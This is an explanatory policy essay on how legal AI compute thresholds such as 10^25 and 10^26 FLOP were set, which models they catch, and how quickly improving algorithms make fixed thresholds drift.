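# AI thresholds fixed on unrepresentative measurements: why they are hard to revise, and how they can be

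## What does it mean for a threshold to rest on an unrepresentative measurement?

In law, a threshold is a number at which a duty or prohibition begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes it as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and treats whoever is above that value more strictly than whoever is below. American law has many such rules. The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. The parts of a toy that a young child can touch may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead. Laws on artificial intelligence and several proposed treaties work the same way, and most of them count the arithmetic operations used to build a model.

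Whoever sets a threshold chooses the number using data from a particular period and a particular set of cases. If those data poorly represent the years in which the rule applies, the rule can govern the wrong conduct, even if everyone measured honestly and drafted carefully.

### What the number counts, and why regulators chose it

Developers train an AI model by running data through a very large set of adjustable values, called parameters, and repeatedly correcting those values. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. Chip makers rate the speed of their chips in FLOP per second, whereas *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute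 Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, reaching the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand such chips a year.

Regulators worry about large-scale harm, but they can't measure it directly. A law that applied to "advanced systems" without defining them would leave developers guessing whether it covered their models. So regulators use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they can't measure.

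Compute has practical advantages as a proxy. Developers can calculate it as a single number from a model's design or from chip records. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so firms budget for them and can tell in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. Outsiders can in principle check the number against the records of cloud companies, which bill by the chip-hour. Heim and Koessler add that a developer cannot easily avoid the threshold, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. They also note that the threshold exempts small firms, estimating that the compute costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. A test of what the model can do lacks these advantages, since nobody can run it before the model exists and a developer can train a model to score low.

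*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that, in practice, a law may depend on developers reporting their own figures, and that the industry has no standard way of measuring them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York policy as a warning that when firms alone decide whether a rule covers them, very few may conclude that it does.

The link between compute and harm is the weak part of the case. It has three steps. More compute goes with lower *loss* (the model's prediction error), in regular patterns called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the imperfections compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each step had a correlation of 0.8 and that each quantity depended only on the one before it, in a straight-line relationship. The correlation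 between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

### Lines that sort and lines that forbid

How much the crudeness matters depends on what happens at the line. A *scope threshold* determines who must comply with further duties, such as reporting or testing. A *limit* is a line that nobody may cross. The AI Act's line is a scope threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they often contain both. Four of the eight give figures. The limit on training compute is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two, and three of the four also set a lower line, at a hundredth of the limit, where monitoring or licensing begins. Part of the thousandfold spread in the limits surely comes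 from differences in what the drafters want to prevent, but it also suggests that the data do not determine the number very precisely.

When a scope threshold catches the wrong model, the decision can be reviewed. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and Heim and Koessler want firms to be free to drop precautions that testing shows to be unnecessary. The mistake wastes time and money only until it is corrected. A limit allows no such review, because the number alone decides whether an activity is permitted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes from this that compute is too imperfect a proxy to settle whether a risky activity may go ahead.

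*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide, does not accept that conclusion. It concedes that compute is an indirect proxy but would still use it as a limit, arguing that capability tests cannot cover every danger and that a compute limit lets authorities step in early. The disagreement is about how many harmless projects to forbid in order to stop a single catastrophic one, which measurement won't settle. A second look also helps only with models above the line. A dangerous model below a scope threshold is not examined at all unless the law provides another way to cover it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model on other criteria, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the threshold.

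### Four ways a measurement window misleads

A threshold's *measurement window* is the period and set of cases used to set it. The *baseline* is the reference value drawn from that window, against which people judge later conduct. Some thresholds explicitly include a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. A model crosses it by making AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. The trend is the baseline, and it depends heavily on which years are used to calculate it. If progress in those years averaged 10 points a year on some index, the threshold is a pace of 50 points a year. If it averaged 15, the threshold is 75. A pace of 60 sustained for three months would cross the first threshold but not the second.

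A window is *unrepresentative* when its data mislead about the period in which the rule applies. This can happen in four ways.

**The measurement was taken during an unusual period.** Someone who times their drive to work during the school holidays, then promises to arrive by nine every day, will be late from the first week of term. A baseline for research speed would have the same defect if it were measured during a slow period, because progress would cross the threshold just by returning to normal.

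**The measured cases were unusual.** If a clinic set its normal range for resting pulse by measuring members of a running club, it would send many healthy people for tests, because runners tend to have slower pulses. In AI, the evidence linking compute to capability comes mainly from large general-purpose models and transfers badly to specialised ones. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for narrow biological tasks generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and that scaling laws for them are not well established. Such tools can still be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

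**The link between the proxy and the risk changed afterwards.** A tax that uses engine size as a stand-in for power works well enough until turbochargers let small engines match big ones, even if the original measurements were correct. Something similar has happened with compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run, usually took around 1% as much compute as the main run and at most about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended counting only the main run, and expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. By June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were listing among the defects of compute thresholds a growing shift of compute from training to *inference*, the stage at which the finished model answers questions. A model that spends longer on each answer can do better without extra training.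 *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times, though the true factor will vary from task to task. The same paper finds that every existing regime counts training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference.

**The instrument was biased, or reached its ceiling.** A bathroom scale may read three kilos light, or it may stop at 120 and show the same figure for everyone heavier. Cybercrime statistics are biased like the first scale. Anterola and colleagues compare the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The larger figure is global and includes spending on defence, so the gap doesn't measure under-reporting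 alone. But they are still right that a threshold calibrated only on reported losses would start from far too low an estimate of the harm. AI tests can also reach a ceiling. On one set of written questions about biological threats, recent models score at or near the top, so the test can no longer distinguish a model that has just reached that level from one that is far more capable.

### Wrong at the start, or right and then stale

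A threshold based on an unusual period, an odd sample or a biased instrument is wrong from the day the law takes effect. A threshold that was right at first can also go out of date because the link has changed. The two failures look alike from the outside, since the threshold is in the wrong place in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to measure the original period again with better tools. If the threshold doesn't fit even the new measurements of that period, it was wrong from the start. If it fits them but not this year's data, it has gone out of date.

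The remedies differ, and the wrong one can do little good. Suppose that dangerous models begin at 2 × 10^24 FLOP but the law sets its threshold at 10^25. Suppose also that the law includes a formula that halves the threshold every year as training methods improve, and that the formula tracks those improvements perfectly. The threshold is still five times too high every year. The law needed better measurement before anyone picked the number, and one correction. When a threshold has gone stale, one correction helps only for a while, so somebody must have both the power and the duty to keep *recalibrating* it, that is, changing it so that it serves its original purpose again. A test on which all the scores now bunch at the top may have been a good instrument when the drafters adopted it, but moving the pass mark doesn't help. For this sort of reason, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers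 provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the value.

The best-known objection to compute thresholds covers both failures. The researcher Sara Hooker, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". If she is right, the first number may have been wrong already, and even a good one will not last. Supporters of governing AI through compute conceded the second point early on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the approach is promising largely because of empirical facts that could change, and names progress in algorithms and hardware among the things that could undermine it.

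### Who pays for each error

A misplaced threshold can cover too many models or too few. When it covers too many, developers pay for reports and tests that protect nobody, and the regulator gives attention to harmless models. The number of models above a low threshold can grow quickly. In 2017, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute; by the time of *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, more than 200 had. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and warned of the strain on regulators and on a growing number of developers. A rising count does not by itself prove that a threshold covers too many models. If all 165 turn out to be dangerous, the threshold is right to include them, and the regulator needs more staff.

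When a threshold covers too few models, people who had no part in setting it suffer harm that a test or safeguard would have prevented. Careful developers above the threshold are also disadvantaged, because they have duties that a rival just below it escapes. A firm knows what compliance costs it and can complain to a legislator, while the future victims of an untested model don't know who they are. We should therefore expect more pressure to raise thresholds than to lower them, regardless of which change the evidence supports.

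A single threshold can make both errors at once, covering a huge, harmless model while missing a small, dangerous one. Moving it then reduces one error but increases the other, and it is often unclear which way to move it. Heim and Koessler observe that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since the same capability now takes less compute, but also to raise it, since more startups and academics can now train models of a given capability and would come under the rules. If the parties to a treaty keep lowering its limit to keep up with better algorithms, they may also reach one that they can no longer check. Koopmanschap and Barten, relying on a single analysis, report that satellites reliably pick out computing sites of roughly 10,000 high-end AI chips or more. They add that smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings.

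This seems to favor thresholds that officials can change quickly, and experience with other technologies supports that. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that legal definitions became useless or even counterproductive when lawmakers failed to update them in time. But a threshold also has to stay in place when keeping it is difficult. If a firm or government expects the number to move under pressure, it has every reason to apply pressure instead of complying, so a threshold that is easy to change may bind nobody. Making it hard to change ensures that it binds, but it may then go on binding the wrong conduct long after everyone can see the problem.

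## Where did the 10^25 and 10^26 lines come from, and which models do they catch now?

Officials settled on the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds in the last three months of 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required American companies to notify the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. In December the negotiators of the European Union's AI Act agreed on a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", which places extra duties on its developer.

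Neither text explains its number. In his April 2024 article *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim inferred the reasoning from where the lines fell. He inferred that the EU wanted the new duties to cover models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and that the White House put its line above all existing models because it judged none of them worrying enough.

Estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of training compute, fit this account. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the first Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25, but marks both estimates as low-precision. On these figures, the European line of 10^25 is about half of GPT-4's compute, and the American line of 10^26 is nearly five times GPT-4's compute.

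If Heim is right, officials based both numbers on the training compute of a few well-known models. In 2023 nobody had measured, or could have measured, the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. The executive order set 10^26 as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. It also set a much lower line, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By April 2024 one model appeared to have crossed that line, but no publicly known model had reached 10^26.

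Placing a line just above the current models makes sense if the next ones will be much larger, and in 2023 there was good reason to expect that. Growing computing power had driven AI progress for most of the previous five years, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). Heim expected each new generation of models to need roughly ten times the training compute of the last.

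Much of his case for a line like 10^26 depended on that expectation. A developer who wanted to hide a tenfold larger run by splitting it among cloud companies would need more than ten of them, each with a lot of spare capacity. The industry had no standard way of counting operations, but this didn't matter much because a model would usually clear the line by a wide margin or fall well short of it.

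Heim allowed for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. He estimated that these were equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and he advised regulators to leave a safety margin. Taken literally, his estimate means that a regulator worried about what a 10^26 model can do without such improvements should set the line between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. But he didn't expect the improvements to let a model "skip multiple generations" of scaling.

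### The American number outlives the order

President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out the following month and was the first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's dataset, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). So the main American line never applied to a publicly known model already on the market. It may have applied to Grok-3 during training, since the order covered runs in progress and xAI must have done much of the work before the rescission.

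By then other rules had adopted the number. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls issued in January 2025, used 10^26 to identify "controlled models". California adopted the same figure in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use it too.

There were sensible reasons to keep the figure, since companies already knew it and a run of that size costs enough that small developers would be unaffected. But the states were adopting a number from 2023, and by September 2025 lawmakers could have seen that the evidence behind it had shifted. In February, OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, which was larger than its predecessors, and many people found it disappointing. In August it released GPT-5, which by Epoch's estimate used less *pretraining* compute than GPT-4.5. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which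 a model learns to predict text.) Transformer noted that xAI's Grok 4, the model with the most pretraining, did not seem markedly better to observers than smaller rivals.

Given these releases, a legislature choosing the threshold from scratch in 2025 would have had less reason than the White House had in 2023 to expect the leading models to pass 10^26 soon and by a wide margin. But there were only a few releases, and the few months they covered could also have been unusual, so they didn't prove 10^26 wrong.

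### Counting the models above 10^25

The European line, by contrast, covered GPT-4 and a handful of other models in 2023. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. It named another 22 that it believed were below the line but could not confidently rule out.

To find them, Epoch's staff searched recent releases from the companies with enough hardware for such a run, benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They could calculate a model's compute fairly directly if its developer had published its size and the amount of training data, or if the hardware and training time were known. For several other models, they estimated compute from test scores, using a curve for each test fitted to models whose compute was known. For video generators, they had to rely on users' ratings of the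 results and the amount of hardware the company owned.

The quality of the evidence therefore varies considerably across the list. Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight of those ten.

It also tested the score-based method on models whose true compute it knew, and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the seven test estimates wrongly put a model above the European line. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. Twelve models on the list have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, close enough to the line that an average error could have put them over it, though Epoch calculated several of those estimates more directly.

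Inflection-2.5 is a borderline case. Its developer said training it took 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, just under the 10^25 line. Epoch still listed it at 1.0 × 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model for which the company had reported that amount.

The count also depends on what is treated as one model. Epoch leaves out variants built on a base model that is already on its list, so the many modified versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B add nothing to the total. Yet the list has separate entries for GPT-4o and for o1 and o3, OpenAI's first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch thinks it likely that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If all three share a base, applying the rule strictly would cut the total to 31. A regulator who counted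 every deployed variant would get a far larger number. This is one reason to be careful with second-hand reports of "the number of models above 10^25".

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and by that standard its 10^25 line may now catch too many. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure, 19 used less than a tenth of the compute of Grok-3, the largest on the list. Training compute of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure for Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain, put a model near the top in 2023 but well down the list by 2025. If compute tracked capability closely, most of the 33 models above the line would no longer belong to the class that the Act describes. They might still deserve scrutiny, since a model doesn't become safer when someone builds a bigger one, but that isn't the reason the Act gives.

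### Projections to 2028 and beyond

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a central figure of 165. Even the low end of that range is about three times Epoch's mid-2025 count. For 10^26, the interval is 45 to 148.

In May 2025, Epoch AI made its own projection of how many models will pass 10^26. It first estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, hardware prices and run length. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that record as it has been since 2010. If past trends continue, about 30 models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The figures are about 10 and 61 if investment stalls, and about 80 and 528 if it grows rapidly.

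Steady growth between Epoch's two central figures would give about 120 models at the end of 2028, well inside Kumar and Manning's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two forecasts extrapolate largely from the same data. Epoch also counts only "notable" models, meaning those that are widely cited, widely used, expensive to train or otherwise important. This leaves out many models far below the frontier. At the time of the forecast, Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23, and only 156 of them counted as notable.

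The number of models over the line grows mostly because the line stays fixed while the largest training runs get bigger. In Epoch's central scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The rest of the 235 are older or smaller.

All of this assumes that training runs keep growing. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would raise the record more than tenfold between Grok-3's release in February 2025 and September 2026. Yet in September 2026 the largest run known to Epoch was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, hardly more than Epoch's estimate for Grok-3. The public record doesn't show whether companies had slowed down or had stopped releasing enough information for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs.

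### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, made the same claim on 4 December. He added that many of the models had used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site.

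If the claim is right, the threshold that California, New York and Illinois adopted to identify frontier models misses most of the year's output from a leading developer.

Kaplan was answering a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the industry agree on a speed limit based on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error at the end of pretraining. Kaplan objected that companies can now make a model much more capable without changing that number. They do it through *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and its developers reward success.

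He supported this with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one measure of capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores of OpenAI's models were more spread out, and the table lists them beside the compute estimates from Epoch's mid-2025 list.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) | Epoch AI's estimate of training compute |
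|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | no figure |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | no figure |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four and came third in capability. A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped it before it stopped o3, the strongest model in the table. A compute line might well have done the same. A line at 5 × 10^25 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3 if o3 started from a base of about GPT-4o's size and reinforcement learning added little to its total compute, though nobody outside OpenAI can check how much it added.

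In 2024, Heim expected that work done after the main training run could be worth up to a twentyfold increase in compute, but that it would not replace several generations of scaling. Kaplan's figures don't refute that, since GPT-4.5 was at most one generation ahead of GPT-4o. But they show later training overtaking a larger pretraining run, which is enough for a weaker model to be above a compute threshold while a stronger one is below it.

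### How far to trust the figure

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which Claude models are under 10^26 or by how much. The claim covers only "most" models, so the largest and most capable could be well over. No outsider has checked it, and Kaplan's version doesn't corroborate McCandlish's, because both men speak for the same company. Kaplan also gave the figure while arguing against a limit on pretraining, and it helps his argument.

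Anthropic did not explain how it counted, either. Heim recommends counting only the main run, while SB 53 also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a model used 7 × 10^25 FLOP in pretraining and 3.5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. It falls under 10^26 by Heim's method but comes to 1.05 × 10^26 by SB 53's. A difference of that size seldom mattered when each generation was ten times larger than the last, but with frontier models near the line, it can determine whether the law applies.

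Still, the claim is plausible. Anthropic had said much the same about an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, that this was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the correction on his blog. Epoch AI used that description to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic also told Mollick that "future models will be much bigger". That prediction and the claim of December 2026 can both be true if the company has built a few very large models and many smaller ones.

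OpenAI's own data suggest the same, at least up to the end of 2025. Along with his proposal, Pachocki published the pretraining results of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The measurements may be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into units during that period and admits that it tested the models on little text. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

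The same data also count against giving up on pretraining. Results improve again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and Mowshowitz calls the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 a "huge leap". Lower loss can come from better methods or data as well as more compute, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's runs have passed any particular number of FLOP. But 2024 and 2025, when pretraining seemed to have stopped mattering, may turn out to be unrepresentative too. A legislator who abandoned compute thresholds because of those two years would risk repeating the mistake of 2023 in the other direction.

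### What outsiders can still see

Public data are too limited to show exactly which current models each line catches, and they are getting worse. Researchers used to publish the compute behind their models, but Heim noted in 2024 that this was becoming less common, probably for competitive reasons. Epoch filled some of the gaps by estimating compute from test scores. It does not use that method for reasoning models, which may not show the same relationship between compute and score, and most of the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models. When their developers publish neither the model's size nor its training data, estimates have to rely on hints about cost and hardware.

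The European line probably still catches the strongest Claude models. Anthropic's claim gives no lower bound on their training compute, but a model can use far less than 10^26 FLOP and still be above 10^25. The same line also catches dozens of models that nobody would now call advanced. The American line's problem is more serious because it may leave out frontier models.

California's law softens this a little. A company that has trained a model above 10^26 counts as a frontier developer, and if its revenue is above $500 million, it must publish a general safety framework. But a developer must publish a report on a new model only if that model is itself above the line. If a developer releases a highly capable model without such a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was exempt or the developer broke the law.

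## How quickly does a fixed compute line drift?

A compute line drifts when developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that took T0 FLOP at the start takes T0 / g^t after t years. The number in the law stays the same, so by then it is g^t times too high for the models lawmakers wanted it to cover.

The American threshold of 10^26 is about three years old. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives estimates of g from 3 to 60. Compounded annually over three years, that range becomes a factor of 27 at the low end and 216,000 at the high end.

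| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years for what first took 10^26 FLOP | Time until it takes only 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16× | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At 3× a year, a developer would still need two or three million dollars at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed. At 60×, a single A100 chip could do the training in under three weeks. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

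The formula applies to a line that represents a fixed level of capability. A line meant to identify whichever models lead the field would have to rise as the largest training runs grow.

### Where the rates come from

The 3× figure is the oldest. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on predicting text from Wikipedia and an older set of texts. They fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, and a unit of either is worth more in later models. They measure progress by how much that worth grows each year. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

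The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 2–6× a year, citing a 2024 study. The range matches this interval, so the rate policymakers read in 2026 is probably for models from 2023 and earlier. It also covers only pretraining.

The 6× figure comes from a different kind of data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores on 38 standard tests into one capability scale for 179 models released up to late 2025. To separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same recipe at different sizes, so differences in score should reflect compute alone. The researchers attributed any improvement across the leading models that compute could not explain to better methods and data.

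The estimate's weak point is its figure for how much compute a capability point takes, which is based on twelve Llama models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a rate of 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical error included, the full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and his co-authors distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

The highest rates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he took each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to those models. The median slope across levels is a 16× fall in the compute needed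 per year. A weighted average, with weights he chose by judgement, is 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

One level accounts for much of the gap between those two numbers. At a score of 45, the compute needed appears to fall 30,000-fold a year, based on models released within a seven-month span in 2025. Dropping that level and keeping Scher's other weights lowers the average from 57× to about 25×. The level with the best long-run data is 20, roughly GPT-4's score, where eight record-setting models between March 2023 and July 2025 give a fall of 8.6× a year. Lower levels have long-run data too, but their lines also start at GPT-4, because the dataset has no weaker models from before 2023. GPT-4 used more compute than a score of 5 required, so those lines start too high and fall too steeply.

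Scher doesn't take the 60× at face value either. His overall expectation for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. A critic in the comments argued that the method was unreliable, but his own forecast was similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached a score of about 65 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that the lowest-compute model to match it a year later would use 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a fall of about 13×. They disagreed far more about how to describe the fall than about its size. The critic thought such a target overstates real progress, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and to spend extra compute when answering.

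Even the choice of performance target affects the rate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper on image recognition, explains that better algorithms seem to matter little when the target is easy, since early models soon reach it with more compute. When the target is hard, better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress, because early models might have needed any amount of compute to reach it.

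### Catching up is cheaper than leading

Scher distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. *Catch-up* progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. *Frontier* progress is how much better methods improve the leading models for a given growth in compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output. Scher counted models trained this way, but Ho and colleagues excluded them from their 2025 estimate.

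For a compute line meant to guard against a dangerous capability, catch-up is the rate that matters, because a later model that reaches the same capability with less compute can do the same damage. But we can measure catch-up only for capability levels that some model has reached. In 2023 no publicly known model had used 10^26 FLOP, so we can only guess what such a run would have produced with the methods of the time. Both the starting point T0 in the worked example and the rate are therefore uncertain.

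Estimates from 2026 haven't settled the rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the earlier studies and gives a best guess of 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 and 2025 studies, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. At 10× a year, the formula reduces 10^26 to 10^23 after three years. At the ends of the interval, the results are 1.3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^20.

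Other recent estimates are close to the old figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies on an analysis of how quickly the price of using a model that reaches a fixed score falls. After excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the decline is about 3× a year for openly released models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists that figure alongside the 2024 estimate and a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three agree closely, but the 2024 estimate concerns text prediction up to 2023, the 3× figure concerns the cost of running models, and Amodei's figure is a guess. For a capability at GPT-4's level since 2023, Scher's 8.6× is more direct evidence, and it is close to Epoch's central figure.

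### Some gains appear only in large runs

The formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new designs. They compared the transformer, which today's language models use, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

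Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes bring larger gains in bigger runs. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the decade of progress might amount to just 20×. Epoch AI finds the argument persuasive but not conclusive, because it extrapolates results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude.

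If the finding holds, drift should slow over time. As smaller training runs become enough to reach a capability, the same improvements reduce compute by less. This makes the bottom row of the table the least believable. Ho and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that their trend was not compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones.

The finding also makes "the rate of efficiency progress" ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with one modern addition, a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The series gets about 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as plain transformers throughout. A law that adjusted its threshold by this rate would have to specify the older method used for comparison.

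A rate measured while companies were free to scale could also turn out too high or too low under a treaty limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if gains depend on scale, capabilities would eventually stagnate once developers stopped scaling up. But it adds that developers confined to a fixed amount of compute might learn to use small runs better, as university labs already do to some extent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise treats scale-dependence as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

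Better data may explain as much AI progress as better algorithms do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains from improving a model's design between GPT-2 and a recent open model with the gains from replacing a 2019 dataset with a 2025 one. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. Epoch AI also thinks data probably explains why capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Progress from better data need not slow when training runs stop growing.

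### A correction rate has a window too

A law could account for drift by lowering the threshold every year by a set factor. The AI Act allows updates but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, sets no automatic formula. Someone would have to estimate the yearly factor from measurements over some period, which may be as unrepresentative as the period used to set the original threshold.

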